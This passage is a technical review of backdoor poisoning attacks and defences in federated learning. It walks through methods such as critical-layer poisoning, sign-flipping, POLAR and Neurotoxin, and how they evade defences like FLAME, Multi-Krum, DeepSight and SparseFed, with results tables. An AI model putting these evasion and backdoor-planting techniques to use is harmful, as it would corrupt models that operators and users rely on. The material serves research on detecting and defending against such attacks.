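| 6 | 16.7 / 80.9 | 61.0 | 99.6 / 100.0 | 22.7 |
| 8 | 99.3 / 88.9 | 56.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 19.0 |

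With two attackers, the success rate after 100 rounds was about 10 per cent on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, this could be chance. The dataset has ten classes, so a model without a backdoor would also assign about 10 per cent of the pictures to the target class if the test includes pictures from that class. On Tiny-ImageNet, where chance is 0.5 per cent, the rate rose from 1.1 to 10.0 per cent between rounds 50 and 100, so the attack was probably making slow progress and might have succeeded with more rounds.

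Bulyan allows for four attackers among 20 clients, but its guarantee does not rule out a backdoor. With 20 updates and four assumed attackers, it selects 12 updates and, for each weight, averages the four values closest to the median. Four attackers can supply all of those values if they stay close enough to the median, whereas two attackers can supply at most half.

Bulyan also reduces accuracy when nobody attacks. Clean accuracy was 61.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.7 under plain averaging, and 28.9 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 37.8. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain, because the CIFAR-10 model was more accurate with two attackers (66.3 per cent) than with none. Attack success rates also fluctuate, and after 50 rounds on CIFAR-10 the rate was lower with six attackers than with four.

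Flipping small weights can do little to strengthen the response to the trigger, because flipping a weight of 0.001 changes a neuron's total by only 0.002 for each unit of input. Fang and Chen found that F3BA took more rounds to get past Bulyan than past the other defences. The version that succeeded probably relied mostly on training and the optimised trigger, though Fang and Chen did not test it without the flips.

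### Why sign voting saw little change

Fang and Chen found that sign voting reversed the change to about 16 to 24 per cent of the weights in each round. The share was about the same under F3BA as in training without an attack, and noticeably higher under DBA.

Their explanation is that F3BA flips too few weights to affect many votes. Even if every flip changed the outcome of a vote, the share of reversed weights would indeed rise by at most one percentage point. But DBA flips no signs and still caused more reversals. Both attacks also train on triggered pictures, which casts votes on nearly all the weights. The difference must therefore come mainly from the training, possibly because F3BA's optimised trigger requires less of it.

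F3BA's choice of weights may also help the attack. By default, it chooses weights that are moving towards zero, and a flip moves them further in the same direction, past zero. If honest clients are still pushing a weight that way, the attacker's vote matches theirs and the full flip enters the average. This would explain why the default version, with its large flips, worked faster here than the version for small weights.

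Honest clients disagree so often that the reversals made by sign voting are poor evidence of an attack. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) reports that sign voting reversed many weights in a convolutional network even when all clients were honest. Sign voting does better on simple data. In the tests of *FLAIN* (2024), which proposes a different defence, sign voting reduced a backdoor's success rate to zero on MNIST but was less effective on CIFAR-10.

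### DeepSight looks at what a client trained on

In *DeepSight*, Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) try to infer the mix of classes in each client's training data. They argue that an attacker who trains on few triggered examples gets a weak backdoor, which averaging dilutes, and that clipping prevents the attacker from making up for this with a larger update. If the attacker instead trains on many triggered examples, they argue, the target class becomes unusually common in the client's training data, and this shows in its update.

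It shows mainly in the output layer, which has one neuron for each class. A training example changes the weights of its own class's neuron most, so classes that appear often accumulate larger changes. Let $E_i$ be the sum of the absolute changes to the weights and bias of neuron $i$ (the bias is a constant that the neuron adds to its total). The server computes

$$C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

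and counts the classes for which $C_i$ exceeds a certain fraction of the client's largest value. With $P$ classes, this fraction is $1/P$ or 0.01, whichever is larger. The server marks a client as suspicious if its count is no more than half the median count.

In a model with ten classes, the fraction is 0.1. A client with equal numbers of pictures from all classes changes all ten neurons by roughly the same amount, so its count is 10. If the target class's neuron changes ten times as much as each of the others, the other values of $C_i$ are only a hundredth of the largest, and the count is 1. But an honest client whose pictures come almost entirely from two classes may have a count of 2, which is also suspicious when the median is 10.

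To avoid rejecting such clients, the server groups similar updates and decides on each group as a whole. It compares the direction of the changes to the output biases, the values of $C_i$, and how the predictions of the clients' models on 20,000 random inputs differ from the global model's. It rejects a group if the share of suspicious clients reaches a threshold, which *Venomancer* (2024), an attack paper that tests DeepSight, sets at one third. The server then clips and averages the remaining updates.

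Scaling an update does not change $C_i$, so an attacker cannot escape detection by making the update smaller. DeepSight also does not depend on how many weights change. But F3BA's flips would be hard to detect in the output layer. In ResNet-18 with 200 classes, that layer has about 102,000 weights, and roughly 100 are candidates for flipping. DeepSight would have to detect the emphasis that local training puts on the target class, and an easily learned trigger may let the attacker reduce this emphasis.

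Fang and Chen argue that DeepSight fails because its groups become unstable when clients' data differ, so it does little more than plain averaging. They call their data extremely non-IID, but their Dirichlet parameter of 1.0 is fairly moderate. *Defending the Edge* (2025), which proposes a detector called FeRA, includes tests on more skewed data, with a parameter of 0.2.

Their version of DeepSight may be part of the problem. It uses a different clustering algorithm and compares output layers by ordinary distance instead of by $C_i$. Their description also leaves out the clipping step. Even without an attack, this version reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.7 to 64.3 per cent, whereas Rieger and colleagues report a negligible loss. F3BA's success is therefore weaker evidence against DeepSight as originally designed.

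### How much the flips contribute

Fang and Chen tested F3BA against CRFL, a defence that clips the global model and adds noise to it. To measure what each part of the attack adds, they ran it with and without the flips and the optimised trigger. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Dataset and rounds | Training only (%) | With flips (%) | With flips and optimised trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
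| CIFAR-10, 50 | 87.0 | 88.9 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 98.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 50 | 50.8 | 71.4 | 98.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 100 | 65.5 | 67.5 | 99.9 |

The flips made a large difference only on Tiny-ImageNet after 50 rounds, where they added about 21 percentage points. By round 100, the gain had shrunk to two points, so the flips seem to speed up the attack more than they strengthen it. On CIFAR-10, they added one or two points. Optimising the trigger added 10 to 32 points in every comparison.

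Averaging may explain why the flips do so little. Suppose four of 20 equally weighted clients flip a weight of 0.20 and the others leave it unchanged. The average change is $-0.40 \times 4/20 = -0.08$, so the weight in the global model falls to 0.12. If a share $q$ of the clients flip a weight $w$, it becomes $(1 - 2q)\,w$, which changes sign only if more than half of them flip it. Repeated flips by a minority only shrink the weight towards zero. They weaken connections that work against the trigger but cannot by themselves make those connections support it.

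The table doesn't show how much the flips add to an optimised trigger, because it has no result for that trigger without flips. The two may reinforce each other, since the attacker adjusts the trigger and the first layer's signs together. Besides making the attack harder to detect, flipping few weights can make it more successful. When Fang and Chen varied the share of weights flipped against plain averaging on CIFAR-10, flipping too many in the fully connected layers reduced the success rate.

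Later attacks that also optimise their triggers get past some of the same defences. A3FL, for example, adapts its trigger during training. In *Defending the Edge*, it succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time without a defence, 92.4 per cent under sign voting and 91.9 per cent under DeepSight. FeRA, a defence that examines the models' internal representations, reduced the success rate to 1.3 per cent, but this result comes from the paper that proposes FeRA.

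*BackDFL* (2026) compares attacks in decentralised learning, where clients exchange models without a central server. IBA, an attack with an optimised trigger, reached a success rate of at least 50 per cent in 75 per cent of the combinations of defence, dataset and data distribution. A3FL did so in 35 per cent and Neurotoxin in 21 per cent. The paper attributes the difference to the optimised triggers, which suggests that avoiding the weights honest clients use most protects a backdoor less than a well-chosen trigger does.

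These comparisons do not include F3BA, nor do the main tests of *FedBAP* (2025), a defence tested against BadNets, A3FL and an attack on selected layers. It is therefore uncertain how well the newest defences would work against F3BA. Good results against A3FL would be encouraging, because the optimised trigger contributed most to F3BA's success, but they would not show whether a defence can detect sign flips.

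## Poisoning only the layers that matter most

An attacker can also confine a backdoor to a few layers and leave the rest of the update benign. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues found that a backdoor often depends on a small set of layers, which they call backdoor-critical. When they poisoned only those layers, the attack evaded Multi-Krum and FLAME, which had stopped ordinary attacks in the same tests.

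### Finding the critical layers

The attacker trains the global model on clean data to get a benign model, then trains that model further on pictures that contain the trigger to get a backdoored one. Both have the same architecture, so the attacker can swap layers between them.

The attacker first copies one layer at a time from an honest model into the backdoored one and records how far the attack success rate falls. A large fall suggests that the backdoor depends on that layer. The attacker then starts from the honest model and replaces its layers with backdoored ones, beginning with the layer that caused the largest fall. The attacker stops when the success rate reaches 95 per cent of the fully backdoored model's rate, and the layers replaced by then are the critical ones.

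In a small network for Fashion-MNIST, replacing one layer of the backdoored model with the honest model's version removed the backdoor, and inserting the backdoored layer into the honest model created one. In ResNet-18, Zhuang and colleagues found between 4 and 10 critical layers out of 62 (counting a layer's weights and biases separately), depending on the learning rate and the length of training. The number also varied with the trigger. A photo filter needed three layers, while a trigger that changed from picture to picture needed 17.

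Going by the layer sizes they list, the one critical layer in the Fashion-MNIST network holds about 98 per cent of its weights. In ResNet-18, the last layer was critical for all three trigger shapes they compared, and in the standard CIFAR-10 version it has only 5,120 of some 11 million weights. They also found critical convolutional layers in ResNet-18, and one of the later convolutional layers can have 2.4 million weights.

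### Building an update that passes

The attacker trains honest models on the data of the clients it controls and averages them. It then inserts the critical layers from the backdoored model. If $\bar w$ is the honest average, $w_b$ the backdoored model and $v$ a vector with ones for the critical layers and zeros elsewhere, the model it sends is

$$\lambda\, v \odot w_b + \max(0,\,1-\lambda)\, v \odot \bar w + (1 - v) \odot \bar w.$$

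With $\lambda = 1$, the critical layers come entirely from the backdoored model, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ they are an even blend of the backdoored and honest models. Zhuang and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ on CIFAR-10 but 0.5 on Fashion-MNIST, where FLAME detected the attack above 0.6 and Multi-Krum above 0.7. This makes sense if the poisoned layer has nearly all the network's weights, since few honest weights are left to hide it.

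Before sending anything, the attacker simulates the server's selection using its own honest models. If the simulated server rejects the poisoned model, the attacker restores critical layers to their honest state until the model passes.

An attacker that starts from an average of honest models can make a larger poisoned change before its update stands out. Suppose each honest update consists of a part that all clients share and an individual part with a squared norm of 1, and the individual parts are at right angles to one another. The squared distance between two honest updates is then 2. In an average of ten such updates, the individual part has a squared norm of only 0.1, so the squared distance between the average and any other client's update is 1.1. The attacker can add a poisoned change with a squared norm of up to 0.9 before its update is further from the honest ones than they are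 from one another.

On non-IID CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, averaging and restoring layers together raised the share of malicious updates that the server accepted from 51.8 to 93.0 per cent, but raised the attack success rate only from 87.6 to 90.7 per cent. A server that rejects nearly half of the malicious updates may therefore still have a working backdoor in its model.

### Why a whole-vector score can miss it

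*FLAME* (2021) describes a defence in which the server groups updates by the angles between them and keeps a group containing more than half of the clients. The server then clips the updates in that group and adds noise to the aggregated model. The grouping is meant to remove only the updates that deviate most in direction, and the server relies on clipping and noise to weaken any malicious ones that remain.

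The cosine between two whole updates $a$ and $b$ is a weighted sum of the cosines in their layers:

$$\cos(a,b) = \sum_\ell \frac{\|a_\ell\|\,\|b_\ell\|}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}\,\cos(a_\ell, b_\ell).$$

A layer that contributes little to an update's norm therefore has little influence on the result. Suppose honest updates have norm 1, their cosines with one another are 0.5 in every layer, and the critical layers account for 5 per cent of the squared norm. An attacker who reverses an honest update in those layers lowers its overall cosine with another honest update only from 0.5 to $0.95 \times 0.5 - 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. If the attacker also replaces the other layers with an average of ten honest updates, the differences between those updates partly cancel and the malicious update's norm falls to 0.76. The malicious update's cosine with an honest update then rises to $0.45/0.76 = 0.59$, which is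 higher than the cosine between two honest updates.

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) propose AlignIns in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*. It gives each update two scores. The first is the cosine similarity between the update and the current global model. The second is the share of the update's largest entries whose signs agree with the majority of clients. The server rejects an update if either score is an outlier and clips the rest.

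The first score has the same weakness as FLAME's, since the unpoisoned layers can outweigh the poisoned ones. The second depends on how many weights the poisoned layers contain. Suppose the server examines the largest 30 per cent of ResNet-18's entries, or about 3.3 million. If all 5,120 weights in the last layer are among them and have the wrong sign, the score falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. A poisoned convolutional layer with 2.4 million weights could lower it far more, so AlignIns should be more likely to detect an attack on large layers. Zhuang and colleagues did not test their attack against AlignIns, which came later.

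### Results with one attacker per round

Zhuang and colleagues used 100 clients, ten of them malicious. Ten clients took part in each round, always including one attacker. In the non-IID tests, each picture had a 50 per cent chance of going to one of the ten clients assigned to its class. The table compares average attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary backdoor, which alters the whole model, and for the attack on critical layers. FLARE, the last defence listed, compares the models' internal representations of a small set of clean examples held by the server.

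| Rule | VGG-19: whole model (%) | VGG-19: critical layers (%) | ResNet-18: whole model (%) | ResNet-18: critical layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 74.7 | 83.6 | 70.5 | 89.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 7.8 | 75.9 | 4.0 | 90.1 |
| FLAME | 7.8 | 60.7 | At most 7.2 | 90.2 |
| Sign voting | 74.0 | 89.2 | 60.8 | 82.1 |
| FLTrust | 67.3 | 65.4 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| FLDetector | 95.4 | 86.7 | 5.2 | 86.6 |
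| FLARE | 94.5 | 70.2 | 6.2 | 53.7 |

Poisoning fewer layers helped the attacker most against Multi-Krum and FLAME. It made the attack less effective against FLDetector and FLARE on VGG-19, where the ordinary attack already succeeded about 95 per cent of the time.

Multi-Krum accepted 91.0 per cent of the malicious updates on VGG-19 and 93.0 per cent on ResNet-18, compared with 10.1 and 3.0 per cent for the ordinary attack. It kept four of the ten updates in each round, so random selection would have accepted 40 per cent of the malicious ones. Multi-Krum accepted only about 34 per cent of the honest updates. FLAME accepted 93 per cent of the malicious updates on both networks.

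Poisoning few layers got the updates accepted, but the backdoor worked much more often when those layers were the critical ones. Under FLAME with IID data, Zhuang and colleagues poisoned as many randomly chosen non-critical layers as they had critical ones. The server accepted 98.5 per cent of these updates, but the backdoor's success rate was only 3.4 per cent on VGG-19 and 46.5 per cent on ResNet-18, compared with 83.9 and 89.9 per cent for the critical layers.

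The researchers also tried the Subnet Replacement Attack through client updates. It altered about 3 per cent of ResNet-18's weights and succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time when the server averaged the updates, but less than 5 per cent of the time under Multi-Krum and FLAME. An attack on a few convolutional layers can alter more weights and still get past the defences, because the attacker keeps the whole update close to the honest ones.

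An attacker can sometimes evade FLAME without selecting layers. In another test on IID data, the attacker trained the whole model with a penalty for moving away from the global model. With a mild penalty, this attack succeeded 94.1 per cent of the time under FLAME, slightly more often than the attack on critical layers. Multi-Krum rejected all of the attack's updates at every penalty strength tested.

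On the small Fashion-MNIST network, sign voting reduced the layer attack's success rate to zero. Zhuang and colleagues then designed a variant of the attack that reverses the update in the critical layers before sending it, so that the server's reversal restores the backdoor. This raised the success rate to 66.1 per cent. The variant failed on the two larger networks, where sign voting did not reliably reverse the poisoned weights.

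The attack still worked when the malicious share was 2 per cent and an attacker took part in one round in five. It failed at 1 per cent with one attack every ten rounds, probably because averaging gradually removed the backdoor.

### Learning the choice of layers

Testing one layer at a time can miss important layers. If either of two layers can carry the backdoor, replacing only one leaves the backdoor working, so both look unimportant. In *POLAR*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise the swapping method for ignoring such relations and use reinforcement learning to choose combinations of layers.

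POLAR gives each layer $\ell$ a probability $p_\ell$ of selection. At each learning step, the attacker draws 50 random selections, builds a partly backdoored model from each and measures its success rate. The reward $r_k$ for selection $k$ is that rate minus the rate of the fully backdoored model. If $P_\ell(S_k^{(\ell)})$ is the probability of the choice that selection $k$ made for layer $\ell$, the attacker adjusts the probabilities to minimise

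$$-\sum_k \sum_\ell r_k \log P_\ell\bigl(S_k^{(\ell)}\bigr) + \lambda \sum_\ell \log p_\ell.$$

The first term favours selections with higher rewards, and the second lowers the probability of selecting any layer. The reward depends only on models that the attacker builds and tests locally, although Yu and colleagues describe the method as learning from the server's feedback. The attack stays small because the second term penalises selecting layers, not because the attacker has measured the risk of rejection.

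Which layers POLAR poisons matters more than how many. With ResNet-18 under sign voting, it selected five layers at penalty weights of both 10 and 20, but the attack succeeded 90.6 per cent of the time at 10 and only 37.8 per cent at 20.

Yu and colleagues tested POLAR against the same six defences as in the table above. Its largest gain was on VGG-19 under Multi-Krum with non-IID data, where it succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent in their rerun of Zhuang and colleagues' attack. But Zhuang and colleagues had reported 75.9 per cent in the same setting, which would reduce POLAR's lead from about 42 percentage points to 7.5.

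The acceptance rates also differ. In the rerun, Multi-Krum accepted 39 per cent of the malicious updates on VGG-19, roughly what random selection would give, whereas Zhuang and colleagues reported 91.0 per cent. POLAR raised this only to 49 per cent, which was still enough for a high success rate. On ResNet-18 under FLAME, POLAR did no better than the swapping method (92.7 against 93.0 per cent). Its advantage was clearer when attackers appeared rarely. With one attack every five rounds on ResNet-18, POLAR kept a high success rate under sign voting, while the older attack lost almost all its effect.

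Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*, disguise the direction of each layer's update. They use the previous global update, which a client can calculate by subtracting one global model from the next, to estimate how honest clients will change each layer. The attacker then steers each layer's training in the estimated direction, which makes the attack harder to detect even if the server examines layers separately. Yang and colleagues report that the attack got past eight defences and outperformed earlier attacks by up to 54.76 per cent. It became less effective as clients' data grew more uneven, but still outperformed Zhuang and colleagues' attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminate Distance Differences Induced by Backdoor Attacks*, also train selected layers and use clipping to mask the backdoored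 models.

### Scoring layers separately

Comparing clients one layer at a time is the obvious response to all these attacks, but it did not stop the attack by Zhuang and colleagues, who tested it by running Multi-Krum separately on every layer. With non-IID data, the attack's success rate fell from 90.1 to 52.4 per cent on ResNet-18 and from 75.9 to 64.3 per cent on VGG-19. With IID data, it was still 87.3 per cent on ResNet-18 and 94.8 per cent on VGG-19. The poisoned last layer of ResNet-18 stood out, but the poisoned convolutional layers were close enough to those of honest clients to pass, and they carried the backdoor into the global model.

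Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, first look for the layers on which clients disagree most. For each layer, the server computes the average cosine distance between clients' updates,

$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(\Delta_i^\ell, \Delta_j^\ell)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the number of clients and $\Delta_i^\ell$ is client $i$'s update to layer $\ell$. It selects the five layers with the largest distances and groups the clients using those layers alone. In the earlier example, an honest client and the attacker had a cosine of 0.45 or 0.59 over the whole update. In the poisoned layers alone, it would be −0.5.

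Honest clients with different data also disagree, so the server then tries to rescue those it wrongly suspected. It scores every client on a fixed set of middle and late layers and averages the scores over rounds. Abacha and colleagues describe this step inconsistently. They say that honest clients have high scores, but their rule removes clients with unusually high scores and rescues those with low ones. Finally, the server replaces the suspicious layers of each client it considers malicious with the same layers from a similar trusted client, and gives the repaired model a weight of 0.3 instead of 1. A false positive therefore harms an honest client less than complete rejection would.

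Abacha and colleagues compared the defence with FLAME and AlignIns using 20 clients, four of them malicious, and non-IID data. The table gives the shares of malicious and honest clients that each method flagged, as ranges across three attacks that do not target particular layers.

| Data | FLAME: malicious / honest (%) | AlignIns: malicious / honest (%) | FedSurrogate: malicious / honest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
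| MNIST | 100 / 31.9–32.0 | 35.7–99.3 / 27.8–49.2 | 99.5–100 / 1.1–1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.8–100 / 31.4–31.5 | 29.7–37.5 / 56.2–58.0 | 99.8–100 / 1.1–1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8–100 / 31.9 | 30.5–35.0 / 40.3–42.2 | 99.0–99.8 / 5.2–9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 / 31.9 | 95.8–100 / 6.2–28.9 | 98.8–99.8 / 2.3–7.9 |

FLAME's false positive rate hardly changes across datasets, which suggests it comes more from the method than from the data. FLAME usually requires a group of at least half the clients plus one, or 11 out of 20. If it keeps exactly 11 honest clients, it rejects the other five of the 16 honest clients, or 31.3 per cent.

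On CIFAR-10, AlignIns flagged honest clients more often than malicious ones. With IID data, however, it kept the success rates of the same attacks below 0.3 per cent, so differences between honest clients seem to be the main problem. Its results on Fashion-MNIST differ between studies. Abacha and colleagues measured attack success rates of about 95 per cent under AlignIns with a small network. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) reports 2.7 to 8.4 per cent for an ordinary backdoor in the larger ResNet-9.

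Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate against Zhuang and colleagues' attack. On CIFAR-10, the defence held the attack's success rate to 1.1 per cent, but it flagged 16.4 per cent of honest clients, or between two and three of the 16 in a typical round. This contradicts Abacha and colleagues' statement that the false positive rate stays below 10 per cent for all datasets and attacks. On CIFAR-100, the rate was only 1.8 per cent. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.7 per cent, compared with 87.9 per cent when the defence faced an ordinary centralised backdoor.

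They also designed two attacks for an adversary who knows the defence. In the first, each attacker also trains an honest model and keeps every layer of the backdoored update close in direction to the honest update. In the second, the attacker poisons only the layers whose directions already match best. Neither attack succeeded more than 2.6 per cent of the time. The first resembles Yang and colleagues' attack but imitates the attacker's own honest update instead of the previous global update, so the result may not apply to their attack. Abacha and colleagues did not test POLAR.

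The conditions also favoured the defence. Malicious clients trained for five passes over their data and honest ones for two, which probably made the malicious updates more distinctive. Every client took part in all 100 rounds, so the server had a long record of each. When ten of 100 clients take part in each round, as in Zhuang and colleagues' tests, the server receives an update from a typical client only once in ten rounds and has much less history to tell a persistent attacker from an honest client with unusual data.

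## Defences that limit which weights a client can influence

FedSurrogate and similar defences have to decide which clients are malicious. A server can avoid that decision by limiting what every client can change. It can apply only the largest changes, confine each client to part of the model, or accept a ranking of connections instead of new weights. A backdoor that needs few weights may fit within a tight limit, so protection depends on which weights clients can change as well as how many.

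### Applying only the largest changes

Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, let the server change only $k$ weights in each round. The server clips the clients' updates and averages them. It adds this average, $\bar\Delta_t$, to a memory $m_t$ of changes it has not yet applied. It then applies the $k$ largest entries, ignoring their signs, and keeps the rest for later rounds:

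$$a_t = m_t + \bar\Delta_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\mathrm{top}_k(a_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = a_t - \mathrm{top}_k(a_t).$$

The full algorithm also uses momentum, which carries part of each round's change into the next.

An attacker needs large entries to get into the top $k$, and clipping limits how large they can be. The method needs both top-$k$ selection and clipping. When Panda and colleagues removed the clipping, the attacker enlarged the update and succeeded on every picture it targeted.

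Selecting entries by size seems poorly suited to stopping an attack on few weights, because concentrating a change makes its entries larger. In the earlier example with ten clients and a million weights, the attacker still raised each of 100 weights by 0.0045 after clipping and averaging. The honest entries were all around 0.001 or smaller, so a server that applied only the 1,000 largest entries would include all 100 of the attacker's.

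Real updates are less even, with most of their length in a small number of weights. Suppose 1,000 weights account for 90 per cent of each honest update's squared norm, and honest clients agree on how to change them. Each of these entries is then about 0.03, and the attacker's 0.0045 is too small to be selected. An attacker who drops the honest part of the update and puts the whole permitted norm of 1 into a few weights can still get them selected, but only if there are 13 or fewer. SparseFed would therefore stop a backdoor that needs to change 100 weights at once, but might let through one that needs to change ten.

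The memory also helps an attacker who repeats a small change, because the server postpones small changes instead of discarding them. If the attacker sends the same 0.0045 in every round, the accumulated change would reach the required size after about seven rounds, unless honest updates cancel it.

### What the robustness bound covers

Panda and colleagues also derive a limit on how far an attack can move the model. They measure the distance between the poisoned model and the one that training would otherwise have produced, by adding up the absolute differences in all the weights. After $T$ rounds, their limit is

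$$R = \Lambda\,(1 + wc)^{\Lambda}\,(\rho + 2\gamma), \qquad w = \min(d, 2k).$$

Here $\rho$ is the most that attackers can add to the average in one round, $\gamma$ limits the error from applying only some of the entries, and $\Lambda$ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds. The constant $c$ limits how much a change in the model can change any one entry of the update computed from it.

The bound accounts for an early attack's effect on later honest updates, which change because honest clients then train from a slightly different model. If the server applied every entry, $w$ would equal $d$, the number of weights in the model, which is about 6.6 million for the CIFAR-10 network. With $k = 1{,}000$, $w$ drops to 2,000. Unlike Krum's guarantee, the bound does not require clients to have similar data.

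However, the proof has a gap because its last step relies on $1 + wc\lambda \le (1 + wc)^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the learning rate in each round, and this inequality is false for rates between 0 and 1. The rate in the CIFAR-10 tests peaked at 0.2. At that rate, with $w = 2{,}000$ and $c = 1/4$, which Panda and colleagues calculate for a one-layer network, the left side is 101 and the right side is about 3.5.

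They also give a round-by-round calculation that avoids this step. With the same values and 2,400 rounds, it produces a limit thousands of digits long. On CIFAR-10, they measured a distance of about 31,000 with SparseFed and 73,000 with clipping alone. These measurements support the idea that applying fewer entries keeps the model closer to the course it would follow without an attack, but the formula offers no practical guarantee.

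Even a tight limit on this distance would do little to rule out a backdoor in a few weights, because raising 100 weights by 0.05 each moves the model by a distance of only 5. The theorem does not bound the attack success rate.

### SparseFed's results and their cost

In the tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, on average two of the 100 clients in each round were malicious. Each client in the CIFAR-10 tests had only five pictures, all from one class. The attackers tried to make the model mislabel 500 chosen pictures. On FEMNIST, about one of the 35 clients in each round was malicious, and the attackers tried to make the model read ordinary sevens as ones. None of these attacks added a trigger to the pictures. The table gives the attack success rates.

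| Defence | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | FEMNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6 | 81.4 | 100 | Training failed |
| Bulyan | 36.2 | 81.8 | 100 | Training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6 | 23 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

All the defences in the table included clipping. The malicious clients sent identical updates, so they looked like a group in agreement among honest clients who had little in common. SparseFed did less well in a further CIFAR-10 test with 200 attackers among 10,000 clients, where the attack's success rate was 25.6 per cent against SparseFed and 100 per cent against clipping.

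Panda and colleagues say that SparseFed lowers clean accuracy by no more than 1 per cent, but their measurements show larger losses. Without attackers, a CIFAR-10 model reached 90.0 per cent accuracy with no defence and 88.0 per cent with clipping. SparseFed reached 87.0 per cent when the server applied 50,000 entries per round (0.8 per cent of the weights), 83.2 per cent with 5,000 and 79.8 per cent with 1,000. The claim therefore holds only with 50,000 entries and only in comparison with clipping. The paper gives both 1,000 and 5,000 as its usual setting for CIFAR-10, so the low attack success rates probably came with an accuracy loss of more than 1 per cent.

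SparseFed has a practical advantage over Krum and the median. It selects entries from the sum of the updates, so it could work with secure aggregation if clients can prove that their updates are within the norm limit. Panda and colleagues sketched a cryptographic proof for this but did not build it.

### Hiding where honest clients rarely write

A backdoor usually fades after the attacker leaves, because honest clients overwrite the weights it depends on. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack meant to prevent this by placing the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change much. The attacker finds the weights that moved most in the last update to the global model, then trains on poisoned data without changing them. This works if the weights that moved most in one round are likely to do so again in the next.

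A Neurotoxin attacker usually leaves between 1 and 5 per cent of the weights alone and may change all the others. The attack is therefore not limited to a few weights, and a server that counts altered weights would find little difference from ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds from when the attacker leaves until the attack success rate falls below 50 per cent. Ten clients took part in each round, and the attacker controlled one of them during the attack. The server clipped all ten clients' updates. The table compares Neurotoxin with the same attack without marked weights.

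| Data and backdoor | Rounds with an attacker | Ordinary lifespan | Neurotoxin lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, first set of phrases | 40 | 11 | 67 |
| Reddit, first set of phrases | 100 | 55 | 235 |
| Reddit, second set of phrases | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| Reddit, third set of phrases | 100 | 159 | 173 |
| CIFAR-10, one class mislabelled | 250 | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-100, one class mislabelled | 200 | 943 | 1,723 |

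The gain was largest when the ordinary backdoor would have disappeared quickly, as with phrases made of common words, and small when it would have lasted a long time anyway. In GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million weights, backdoors were so easy to plant that Neurotoxin offered no significant advantage.

An attacker who avoids too many weights loses the benefit. With the second set of Reddit phrases and 80 rounds of attack, avoiding 3 per cent of the weights extended the backdoor's lifespan from 78 to 187 rounds. Avoiding 15 per cent cut it to 22 rounds, and avoiding 35 per cent cut it to one. Some of the weights that honest clients use most are apparently also useful for the backdoor.

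Zhang and colleagues report that Neurotoxin affects clean accuracy no more than the ordinary attack does, which is true for the Reddit model but not for CIFAR-10. On Reddit, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point under both attacks. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 67.5 per cent to 65.2 after the ordinary attack and to 62.3 after Neurotoxin. Accuracy recovered once the attackers had left, but a server that tested the model during the attack might have noticed the drop.

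Added noise weakens Neurotoxin more than it weakens the ordinary attack. In one Reddit test, it shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 to 41 rounds and the ordinary backdoor's from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because honest training normally changes the weights Neurotoxin uses very little, so the noise is larger relative to those changes.

### When SparseFed meets Neurotoxin

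SparseFed applies only the largest changes to the model, and these usually fall on weights that honest clients are also changing. The Neurotoxin attack avoids those weights so that honest clients will not overwrite the backdoor. An attacker facing SparseFed therefore has to choose between weights where the backdoor is likely to enter the model and weights where it is likely to last.

Zhang and colleagues tested SparseFed against Neurotoxin on the Reddit model. SparseFed weakened the attack but did not stop it, and Neurotoxin's backdoor still lasted longer than the ordinary one. Ashwinee Panda and Prateek Mittal worked on both the SparseFed and Neurotoxin papers, so there is a fair chance that the defence was set up properly.

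Several features of SparseFed could explain the partial failure. Neurotoxin avoids the weights that moved most in the previous round, but the server selects weights using the current round, so the two sets can differ. The server's memory also lets small malicious changes build up until they are large enough to apply. Once such a change is in the model, SparseFed may even help preserve it, because honest clients' corrections to a weight that usually changes little must also build up until they reach the top $k$.

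An ordinary backdoor lacks this protection. When Panda and colleagues tried model replacement on a Reddit model, the backdoor entered slightly faster under SparseFed than under clipping alone, but disappeared much faster.

They also tested an attacker who knows which $k$ weights the server will change and puts the whole update there. This barely improved the attack. They consider such knowledge unrealistic, though any client can see which weights changed in the last round by comparing two global models. They did not test an attacker who avoids competing with honest clients and instead puts the whole permitted norm into ten weights that those clients barely change.

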